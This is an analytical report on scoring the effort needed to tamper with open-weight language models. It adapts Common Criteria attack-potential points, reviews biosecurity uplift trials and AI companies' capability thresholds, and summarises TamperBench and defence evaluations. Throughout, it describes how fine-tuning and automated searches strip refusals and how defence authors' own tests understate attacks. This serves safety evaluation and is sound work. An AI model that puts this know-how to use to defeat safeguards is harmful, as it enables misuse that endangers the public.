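Elapsed time is the time needed to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out. Knowledge means information about the particular product, such as its internal design, while expertise means general skill. The window of opportunity reflects how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many samples the attack uses up. If the attacker can't get enough access, the attack isn't feasible in that setting and so doesn't receive a score.

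An attack that totals 0–9 points is rated Basic, 10–13 Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 Moderate, 20–24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. Evaluators list the possible attacks on a product, score them and test them where necessary. A product fails if an attack succeeds with a score at or below the level of resistance its developer claimed. In an example from Common Criteria, a developer claims that a product resists High attackers, but an attack worth 21 points succeeds. The product therefore fails the claim and counts as resistant only to Moderate attackers.

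Common Criteria defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but its scoring table assigns no points for motivation. According to the methodology, the probability of an attack is hard to derive from motive, except at the extremes, and an asset's value is subjective. Motive instead influences which attackers the developer plans for, before scoring starts. STIX, by contrast, records an actor's motive in detail but does not estimate how much effort a particular attack would take.

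The following scores illustrate how the method might apply to weight tampering and do not come from an evaluation laboratory. They assume that all three attacks succeed. In the first, someone with no relevant skill runs a ready-made tool on an open-weight model within a day. In the second, a proficient engineer fine-tunes the model for a week on ordinary equipment. In the third, experts from different fields work on it for three months with specialised equipment.

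| Factor | Ready-made tool, one day | Proficient engineer, one week | Several experts, three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Expertise | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **0** | **4** | **22** |
| **Rating** | Basic | Basic | High |

The points come from the November 2022 edition. ISO (2026) has since published a new edition of its parallel text.

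Knowledge scores zero in every column because these attackers use only public information, including the weights. It could score more if the attack depended on something the developer had kept secret, such as the data used to train a safeguard. The window of opportunity scores zero because the attackers can make as many copies of the weights as they like and nobody can detect their work. These two factors can contribute up to 21 of the table's 57 points, and publishing the weights removes those points for every attacker.

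If the engineer's week of work required sensitive design information and a week's access to a guarded product, the total would rise from 4 to 15, which is rated Moderate. Knowledge would add 7 points and a moderate window of opportunity would add 4. The engineer's skill, equipment and time would stay the same.

The third total depends on two judgements. Common Criteria reserves the "multiple experts" rating for attacks that need expertise in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. A team of only machine-learning experts would score 6 for expertise, which reduces the total to 20. A team that needed both machine-learning and biology experts to alter the model would score 8. Domain skill therefore adds to the score only when the team needs it to change the weights, because any biology a later user needs to cause harm is outside the attack being scored.

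The equipment rating is less certain. The methodology classifies hundreds of PCs linked over the internet as specialised equipment, but very expensive equipment may be classified as bespoke. If the experts needed a very costly computing cluster, an evaluator might give 7 points instead of 4. That would bring the total to 25 and raise the rating to Beyond High, even though the attackers' abilities had not changed.

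A safeguard that the engineer's attack defeated would fail all five levels of the scheme's vulnerability assessment, since even the lowest requires resistance to Basic attacks. If the experts' attack were the lowest-scoring one that succeeded, the safeguard would pass the first four levels. Four points is a low score. In the methodology's own worked example, guessing a four-digit access code by hand takes about 42 hours on average and scores 1.

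If knowledge, opportunity and equipment all score zero, time and expertise must supply at least 10 points for an open-weight safeguard to pass the table's lowest level. A successful attack would then have to take at least about three months for a layman, two months for a proficient person, a month for an expert or two weeks for experts from different fields. These four combinations score the same, but the table doesn't show that they are equally effective against a model.

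### Finding an attack and repeating it

The first attacker to defeat a product usually works harder than anyone who copies the attack, and smartcard evaluators score the two efforts separately. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, a guide shared by European certification bodies, calls these efforts identification and exploitation. Identification means finding the attack and carrying it out for the first time. Exploitation means repeating it on another card using the first attacker's instructions. Evaluators then add the two scores, using points and rating bands designed for smartcards.

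The separation is useful because the first success may take a skilled laboratory months and ruin many cards, while a technician may be able to repeat it in a day. Different cards can hold different secrets, so a criminal who wants to attack a thousand accounts may have to repeat the attack a thousand times. The effort of repeating the attack then limits the total damage.

The general Common Criteria method has only one set of points, but it distinguishes the same two stages, identifying a vulnerability and exploiting it. Common Criteria assumes that identifying a vulnerability produces a step-by-step script that an attacker can use on another copy of the product. It also notes that expertise matters less when other people freely distribute easy-to-use attack tools, for example over the internet.

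Suppose the three-month effort in the example is the first successful attack on a new safeguard. Discovering it scores 22. If the experts publish their method and a proficient engineer can apply it to a related model in a week, repeating the attack scores 4 by the same general table. If they turn it into a tool that a layman can run in a day, repeating it scores 0. Reporting discovery and repetition separately would show that almost anyone could repeat an attack that few people could have discovered.

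A single score also needs a date, because it can change even when the weights and the safeguard don't. The easiest known attack on the safeguard scores 22 the day before the tool is published and 0 once the tool is available.

Even the smartcard method assumes that the second attacker repeats the attack. Someone who downloads an already altered model doesn't have to attack anything, and the same file works for every user. The closest smartcard equivalent would be a broken card that everybody could copy and use. Evaluators could give this reuse a score of zero, but they would then be measuring the effort of obtaining an altered model rather than the effort of altering one.

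### Points designed for other products

The example uses point values designed for hardware and software products, which may not suit language models. Common Criteria acknowledges that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies and environments. Experience with smartcards and operating systems doesn't establish that three months of work on a language model should score 10 points, or that an expert's skill should score twice as much as a proficient person's.

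Adapting the method is normal practice. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) covers one class of equipment and treats access to samples as a factor separate from the window of opportunity. Common Criteria's *Publications* lists a document on attacks against fingerprint verification. These adaptations support the objection to using the general points unchanged, but they also suggest that evaluators could develop suitable points for models.

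The general table gives zero points for time to any attack that takes up to a day, which hides differences that matter in tampering research. The unlearning methods that Che and colleagues undid within 16 training steps could get the same zero for time as a safeguard that resisted nearly a day of training. For many weak safeguards, counting training steps would be more informative than counting days.

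The table has two other gaps that changing the point values wouldn't fix. It has no factor for training data, which can be harder to get than computers when an attacker wants to add specialised knowledge. It also doesn't define success when a safeguard weakens gradually. For example, evaluators would need to decide beforehand whether a drop from refusing 95% of harmful requests to refusing 60% counts as a successful attack.

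Some of the example's conclusions don't depend on how the points are calibrated. The experts use at least as much time, skill and equipment as the engineer, who uses at least as much of each as the person with the ready-made tool, so their order stays the same under any scoring that gives more points for more of each factor. Publication also removes the need for secret access, however many points that access scores. The rating names are less reliable, because a modest change in the points could move the experts out of High. Comparisons that trade one factor against another, such as treating a layman's three months as equal to an expert's one, are the least reliable.

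ISO has a project called "Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology", according to CCUF (2026), a forum for users of Common Criteria. The title doesn't show whether the project covers weight tampering, since attacks on deep learning also include inputs designed to mislead a model without changing its weights. To set points for tampering, evaluators would need evidence of how long people with known skills and equipment spent trying to defeat particular safeguards, and whether they succeeded.

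## Novices and experts in biosecurity uplift studies

Biosecurity researchers already collect similar evidence by giving people of known skill a biology task and recording how far they get with and without a language model. The difference is called uplift. These studies usually sort participants into novices and experts, and OpenAI and Anthropic use much the same categories to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

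In a randomised controlled trial, participants are randomly assigned to work with or without a model. If they chose for themselves, those who used one might be more motivated or more able, and would have done better anyway. The control group gets the ordinary alternative, usually the internet without AI tools. If a fraction p₁ of the people with a model complete the task, against p₀ of the control group, a simple measure of uplift is the risk ratio, p₁/p₀. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. A ratio of 2 means it doubled the success rate, which could be a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

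### Who counts as a novice

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences, so a "novice" could have passed several biology courses. On a 30-point survey of biology experience, 84% of participants scored 10 or less.

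*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer coding tasks. Some participants had already worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, so a novice in biology could be unusually good at getting answers out of a model.

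Researchers tend to identify experts by profession. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems, compares models with virologists answering in their own specialities. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the virologists averaged 22.1% and the best model scored 43.8%. If expertise were defined by test scores, that model and anyone who copied its answers would rank above the average virologist. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that such results left it unclear whether a novice could use a model to do laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do.

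How a study defines novices could affect its result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that prior biology experience changed the benefit. But they could test this on only one task, and their two-week limit excluded anyone with substantial laboratory experience.

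### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of their 153 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the assignment. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, where they worked alone towards stated goals without instructions for reaching them.

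The five tasks represented stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A research virus not known to cause disease served as the stand-in. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, in that order. Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) who had only the internet. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

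This result is weak evidence that the models were useless. Only nine people finished the core sequence, and the interval is wide enough that models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or could have more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The observed rate without models was much lower, and they calculated that at that rate the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

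The models may have helped with individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The steps aren't independent, however, because anyone who reached a late step in a task had already passed the earlier ones.

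Because completion rates were so low, Hong and colleagues ran an analysis after the trial that pooled the five tasks in a statistical model, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. This analysis deserves less weight than one specified in advance, but it does make a very large average effect from those models unlikely, at least for novices like these.

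Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skill is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, offers another explanation, that the models often gave bad advice.

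The reanalysis concerns the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials and a method, a step people can do entirely at a computer. By the original count, 56 of the participants with models had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on work was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice might not have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%.

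Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions, so a similar group of novices might get more help today. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. But they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a person working alone would have to obtain.

Even a much larger uplift wouldn't increase harm by a similar amount. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

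### Tests on paper and on screen

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift on tasks that required no laboratory work. Across eight sets of questions and problems, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models also outperformed the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models or ask colleagues.

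These novices had not necessarily become experts. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so some novices probably made the answers worse. A high score also doesn't show that a novice could recognise a mistake in an unfamiliar situation. The figure of 4.16 measures accuracy on questions, while the figure of about 1.4 from Hong and colleagues measures completion of laboratory tasks.

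A newer trial, reported in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), instead compared novices using a prelaunch version of Reflection's model Beam with novices using Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The small number of participants had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical task involving a dangerous virus, and they did no laboratory work. Reflection wanted to know the marginal risk of releasing Beam, meaning the risk it would add to that from existing models.

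Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, while acknowledging that the sample was small, contained a significant outlier and produced no statistically significant result. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but not whether either helps more than an ordinary internet search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

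The three studies also differ in what the models would refuse to do:

| Study | People | Task | Comparison | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices with little laboratory experience | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Internet without AI | Safety classifiers off |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 self-reported novices | Questions and coding, up to 13 hours | Internet without AI | On |
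| Reflection | A small number of novices | A written plan, five hours | Kimi K3 | Unclear, since a pre-launch version may refuse different requests from the released one |

A safety classifier is an external filter, so switching it off leaves any trained refusals in place. The trial by Hong and colleagues therefore resembles running an unaltered open-weight model at home without a filter. The stand-in tasks were also much less likely to provoke a refusal than a request for help with a weapon.

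### From tiers to thresholds

AI companies use the distinction between novices and experts to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model requires stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

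In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI is revising the framework. OpenAI still used both levels in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol High in biology and chemistry, according to the assessment quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for non-novel weapons, called CB-1 in *CB Threat Models*, and another for novel weapons, called CB-2 in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

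| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could make | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, first route | An expert | A highly dangerous new threat | None given |
| OpenAI Critical, second route | Nobody, because the model completes the work through connected equipment | A regulated or new biological threat | None given |
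| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science or engineering degrees | A non-novel weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | None given |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | A new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

These definitions combine two scales, the skill of the person who gets the help and the novelty of the weapon. High and CB-1 pair people of modest skill with known weapons, while CB-2 and the first route to Critical pair more capable people with new ones. This pairing is reasonable because inventing a weapon usually takes more ability than reproducing one, but some combinations of skill and novelty don't clearly fit any level.

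If a model saved an experienced virologist months of work on a known agent but didn't help people with basic training, it would cross none of these thresholds, although it might still make an attack more likely. A model that enabled a novice to create a new weapon would probably cross the upper thresholds anyway, because it could presumably help an expert do the same.

The second route to Critical involves no human, so it doesn't grade a person's skill. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes a relevant test that measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own with harmless organisms. This route also includes regulated threats, which need not be new, so a model could reach Critical without helping anyone invent a new threat.

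CB-2 has also moved away from grading the person, and now compares the model with a specialist whom a team can't recruit. According to ConductAtlas, the threshold used to refer to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May 2026, the test has been whether a model could replace one of the few people, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whose expertise such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes.

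The studies' participants don't quite match the people the thresholds describe. Zhang and colleagues' participants from English and philosophy probably fall below OpenAI's idea of a novice, which requires some relevant background, and below Anthropic's example of a science degree. If a study of such people found no uplift, the model might still help a biology graduate enough to cross the High or CB-1 threshold. Finding large uplift among complete beginners would be more informative, since people with more training could probably use the same help.

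The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares a model with tools available in 2021, while Hong and colleagues' control group used the internet in 2025 and Reflection's comparison group used another recent model. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a task with 2021 tools, 20% with an existing open-weight model and 22% with a new one. The new model's risk ratio is 2.2 against the 2021 tools but only 1.1 against the existing model. A developer could accurately report little added risk even though novices had become much more capable since 2021.

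### Four people and one model

All these tiers grade the user's skill in biology, but not the skill of whoever modifies the model's weights. That makes sense for a closed model, but for an open-weight model both skills affect what a person can do.

In a hypothetical case, four people download the same open-weight model. It refuses dangerous biology questions, and may or may not contain the knowledge to answer them.

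| Person | If the model has the knowledge but refuses | If the model lacks the knowledge | Uplift tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist who can't program | Needs a ready-made tool or an altered copy, but can judge the answers | Can tell what is missing but can't train the model | Expert |
| Machine-learning engineer with no biology | Can probably remove ordinary refusals, but can't reliably judge the answers | Can train the model but may not know which data to use | Novice |
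| Person with both skills | Can probably remove ordinary refusals and judge the answers | Has the best chance of adding it, given enough data and computing power | Expert |
| Person with neither skill | Depends on other people's tools or copies, and can't reliably judge the answers | Can do little | Novice, or below it |

The uplift tiers group the virologist with the person who has both skills, and the engineer with the person who has neither. These are the wrong pairs for predicting who can weaken a refusal. The engineer and the person with both skills could do it themselves, while the other two would need somebody else's work.

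The engineer's place is uncertain even within the uplift tiers. Her degree would fit Anthropic's example of a basic technical background, but OpenAI requires a "relevant" background, and machine learning may not count as relevant to biology. She would have qualified as a novice for the trial by Hong and colleagues. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, she would have been a novice who did the coding tasks.

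Suppose a company gives an open-weight model to 50 people with no biology experience, and none of them gets past its refusals. If none of the 50 can fine-tune a model, the test provides little evidence about an engineer who can, even if she has no biology experience either. The company could say that the safeguard resists people who don't modify the weights. To say that it resists novices in general, the company would also have to recruit biology novices who know how to modify them.

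Domain skill still matters when the aim of tampering is to add knowledge to a model. An engineer might collect thousands of biology documents but be unable to tell which are wrong. The biology data in OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning study of gpt-oss posed a similar problem. A virologist could select better data but would need someone to do the training. Together they could do much of what one person with both skills could do alone.

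The virologist might also ask another AI model for help with the programming. The resulting uplift in modification skill could be large for someone who has never trained a model. The trials by Hong, Zhang and Reflection don't show how large, because they measured help with biology.

For CB-2 models, Anthropic's policy recommends safeguards and security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with "stolen or modified model weights". But its definition of the team doesn't specify which fields the doctorates are in. A team of biologists and a team that also includes machine-learning researchers could both meet the definition, although only the second could easily modify a model.

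### What a study without safeguards measures

Researchers often test models with some safeguards switched off to measure how much help the models could give. The results apply to a novice only if the safeguards wouldn't stop that novice, because someone has removed them, the novice can get around them, or they never worked for the requests that matter. A novice whose requests are refused gets less help than the study suggests.

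A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let u be the risk ratio for novices whose model helps freely, and let a be the share of novices who have such a model. Assume that the others get no help from a model that refuses, and that everyone would have the same success rate without a model. Then

average uplift = 1 + a(u − 1).

If a model without working safeguards gives a novice an uplift u of 1.4, and one novice in ten has such a model, the average uplift is 1.04. If all of them have one, it is 1.4. The novices' biological skill is the same in both cases. The average rises because more of them have access to such a model, perhaps because someone with the skill to modify models has posted an altered copy.

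Zhang and colleagues' study offers some evidence that novices can get help without an altered copy of a model. The models' safeguards were on, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining information relevant to the tasks. This figure is self-reported and concerns research questions that could have harmless or harmful uses, so it may not predict what would happen if participants asked openly for help with a weapon. The models were mostly from the first half of 2025, and later ones may refuse more or less often.

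Testing a model with its refusals in place creates the opposite problem, because the model may refuse questions it could answer correctly. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI offers to approved organisations, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly.

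OpenAI also scored GPT-Rosalind-6 with every refusal counted as a correct answer, which raised the result to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The adjusted score is deliberately cautious, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. Both models are closed, but the same adjustment makes sense for an open-weight model whose refusals an attacker can remove, because the unadjusted score could badly understate what an altered copy would reveal.

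Even a test without refusals measures uplift only from the weights the researchers used. If tampering damaged the model's general ability, novices would get less help than in the test. They might get more if it added knowledge the original lacked. To estimate uplift from an altered model, researchers would have to give that model to participants, and separately record the skill of whoever altered it and the participants' skill in biology.

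## The skills that different weight changes require

Biology uplift studies leave out the skill needed to modify a model, which depends on the change an attacker wants to make. Downloading a model that somebody else has altered takes almost no skill, while teaching a model a difficult new ability may take a team of researchers. The table ranks five kinds of change by the skill they require. This ranking is an illustration, not a published standard, and it ranks tasks, whereas Tse and colleagues rank the people who might do them.

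| Change | What the person must know | What they must choose | What they must be able to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a copy that someone else altered | How to download and run a model | Which copy to trust | Whether the copy answers, and whether its answers are any good |
| Running packaged tampering software | How to install and run a program | Which model to use it on | Whether it worked, and whether the model still has its abilities |
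| Ordinary fine-tuning | How training works and how to prepare examples | Training examples and settings | Whether refusals fell on requests outside the training examples, without much loss of ability |
| Overcoming a safeguard hardened against tampering | Why a standard attack might fail | Which attack to try next, and when to abandon one | Whether a failure came from the safeguard or from poor settings |
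| Adding knowledge or ability that the model lacks | Advanced training methods, and something about the field | Data, practice tasks and tools | Whether the model has improved or has only learnt the test |

Someone who uses an altered copy of a model changes no weights, but they must be able to tell a good copy from a bad one, since anyone can post a file and claim that it answers everything. Someone who uses packaged software can alter a new model before anyone has posted an altered copy. They depend on the programmer's choices, and if the software fails on an unfamiliar model, they probably can't tell why.

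People who fine-tune a model decide for themselves what to train on, how long to train and how strongly each example should change the weights. Too little change leaves the model's refusals in place, and too much damages its ability to do anything useful. Many engineers learn to strike this balance in their ordinary work.

Removing hardened safeguards also requires the skill to work out why an attempt failed. A resistant safeguard and poorly chosen settings can cause similar failures, so an inexperienced attacker may give up on a method that would have worked. Adding knowledge to a model is usually harder still, because it also requires suitable data and the attacker, or someone helping them, must know the subject well enough to recognise a correct answer.

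The order isn't strict, since teaching a model a few simple facts would probably be easier than defeating a good safeguard. The same aim can also belong in different rows, depending on whether the developer taught the model to refuse or kept the knowledge out of its training data.

### Weakening a safeguard by accident

A shop that fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer customers' questions about furniture may end up with a model that also refuses fewer dangerous requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened models' safety training, though less than hostile training did.

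Hossain and colleagues compared harmless fine-tuning with malicious tampering using TamperBench, their toolkit for testing safeguards. They scored models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving more points to answers that complied and were specific and convincing. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious tampering. The 0.35 probably overstates how much harmless fine-tuning typically weakens safeguards. For each kind of fine-tuning, the researchers tried many settings and kept the most harmful result, which someone customizing a model for ordinary use has no reason to do.

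Routine changes other than fine-tuning can also impair a model's safety. Casper and colleagues list pruning and quantization, which people normally use to make models smaller and cheaper to run.

The furniture shop's developer needs only ordinary job skills and doesn't have to know that the model has a safeguard. If they test the altered model only on questions about furniture, they won't notice that it has become less safe. An attacker with the same skills can deliberately choose hostile training data and check whether the model has stopped refusing requests. Intent therefore makes a large difference to the result even when skill is equal, but most attacker tiers don't include it.

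### What TamperBench found

TamperBench provides the broadest evidence on how ordinary fine-tuning can affect a model's refusals. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened with published defences.

The study tested each model against nine kinds of tampering. Two were harmless fine-tuning, meant to imitate accidents, and six were malicious changes to the weights. The ninth altered the model's internal values while it ran and left the weights unchanged. For each model and kind of tampering, a program ran 40 trials to search for effective settings, for a total of 7,560 trials.

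From each search, Hossain and colleagues took the most harmful version that kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They set this limit because a badly damaged model may agree to every request and still be of little use to an attacker.

At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models, and every model's worst-case harmfulness score exceeded 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, that score ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Each score combines a model's compliance and the quality of its answers, so 0.74 doesn't mean that a model complied with 74% of requests. It also doesn't mean that the answers would have enabled someone to cause harm.

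Averaged across the models, the six malicious changes to the weights scored between 0.76 and 0.84, so an attacker who picked a mediocre method and searched for good settings would have done nearly as well as one who knew which method was best.

In a preliminary test, size didn't protect the models either. With a 30-trial search, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-weight relative under the same kind of attack. Hossain and colleagues tested few models that large, though. They also studied only refusals, so their results don't show how much skill an attacker would need to restore knowledge that a developer had kept out of a model.

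### Trials in place of skill

An experienced engineer can often guess which settings will work, while a beginner has to try more of them. Suppose each trial has a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n trials is then

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the engineer's settings work half the time, four trials give more than a 90% chance of at least one success. If the beginner's settings work one time in twenty, 40 trials give about an 87% chance, and 45 give 90%. The beginner can therefore almost match the engineer by trying about ten times as often. An evaluator could imitate attackers of different skill by allowing a mock expert many trials and a mock novice only a few.

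Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest that a model's average score across the malicious attacks reflects how much searching an attacker might need. They report this average alongside the model's worst score. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the average after tampering was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the version without the final stages of training. The worst scores were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. The final training may have made the work somewhat harder for a careless attacker, but it offered little protection against one willing to keep searching.

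An automated search weakens the link between how many trials an attacker runs and how skilled they are. The program picks the settings, runs the training, scores the result and tries again, and it can use earlier results to choose later settings. A beginner who can start such a program can run 40 trials without understanding any of them. The number of trials then depends more on the attacker's computing budget than on their ability. An evaluator who allowed a mock novice only one or two trials would underestimate real novices.

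Deciding what the program should look for still takes some skill. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on lost ability, the search made Qwen3-8B look very harmful, but the model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. An attacker who counted only refusals would have chosen that version, mistaking it for a success. But a programmer who understands this problem can build the limit into the software for all later users.

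A search also covers only the options it is given. If none of them defeats a safeguard, p is zero and more trials won't help. An attacker who faces a new defence may then have to invent a method, which a search over existing ones can't do. The number of trials is therefore a reasonable substitute for skill in ordinary fine-tuning, but a poorer one for overcoming a hardened safeguard.

### When a defence's authors play the attacker

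Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to harden models, and they usually test these defenses by attacking them themselves. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards of a method called TAR even after thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues report that such defenses withstand only several hundred steps when other people attack them. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) gave a lower limit of a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred.

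A safeguard might survive a thousand training steps at one setting and fail within a hundred at another, because steps vary in strength. A reported number of steps therefore measures only how long the safeguard lasted against the attacks the researchers chose.

Authors can choose attacks that are too weak without being dishonest. Casper and colleagues observe that several teams trained their models to resist only a narrow class of tampering, and that a safeguard which withstands some attacks may fail against others. A defence will probably do well if its authors test mainly the kinds of attack they designed it to resist. Outsiders can examine the finished defence for attacks it doesn't cover, sometimes using methods that didn't exist when the authors wrote.

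Researchers who propose a defence have a publishable result once their own attacks fail, so each failed attack encourages them to stop testing. An outsider trying to break the defence has a result once an attack succeeds, and so has a reason to continue after a failure.

Hossain and colleagues showed how much the choice of attacker matters. They tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, then tested them against that attack and a much stronger one. With a defence called Booster, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 after the weak attack, compared with 0.56 undefended. Against the strong attack, neither defence kept any model's score below 0.82. If they had reported only the weak attack, Booster could have looked like a great success on Qwen3-8B.

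TAR had more mixed results. In the hardened model its developers released, TAR reduced the worst-case score by 0.12. But before any tampering, that model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the model scored 24% under a more lenient grader. Casper and colleagues describe the same trade-off in other defences, where models that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

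Outsiders can also test a defence unfairly. Hossain and colleagues ran most defences with the settings from the original papers, and some did better against the weak attack after tuning. The choice of grader also affected the result, since TAR looks considerably more useful under a second automatic grader, which gave the TAR model an average of 0.41 after malicious tampering, against 0.76 for the undefended model. Tests by outsiders are generally stronger evidence than tests by a defence's own authors, but a developer would still want several outside teams and more than one scoring method.

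The developers of these defences are experts in machine learning, and an evaluator might place them near the top of any scale of modification skill. Yet their attacks often turned out weaker than those of other experts, which is a problem for attacker tiers. Anyone who claims that a safeguard "resists experts" therefore needs to specify how many kinds of attack the experts tried, how thoroughly they searched, and whether they had any interest in the safeguard surviving.

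### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which Wallace and colleagues published in August 2025, is the most detailed public example of an attempt to add dangerous abilities to an open-weight model. The researchers assumed a skilled, well-funded attacker who could retrain such a model but not build one. OpenAI considered such an attacker because, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), malicious parties could enhance an open model's harmful abilities, so a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of the changes they could feasibly make.

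Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. In biology, they trained gpt-oss to search the web while it worked. They also gathered public and internal data, and created extra exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols, where early tests had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts. Each of these decisions required someone who could tell what the model was bad at and what practice might help.

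The altered model improved substantially on many biology tests. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's tests, by one point. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran four more tests, on which the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average. It also scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 with web access.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to the removal of refusals and the use of a web browser rather than to new biological ability. The refusals were easy to remove, so an attacker with far less skill might have obtained a good part of the benefit.

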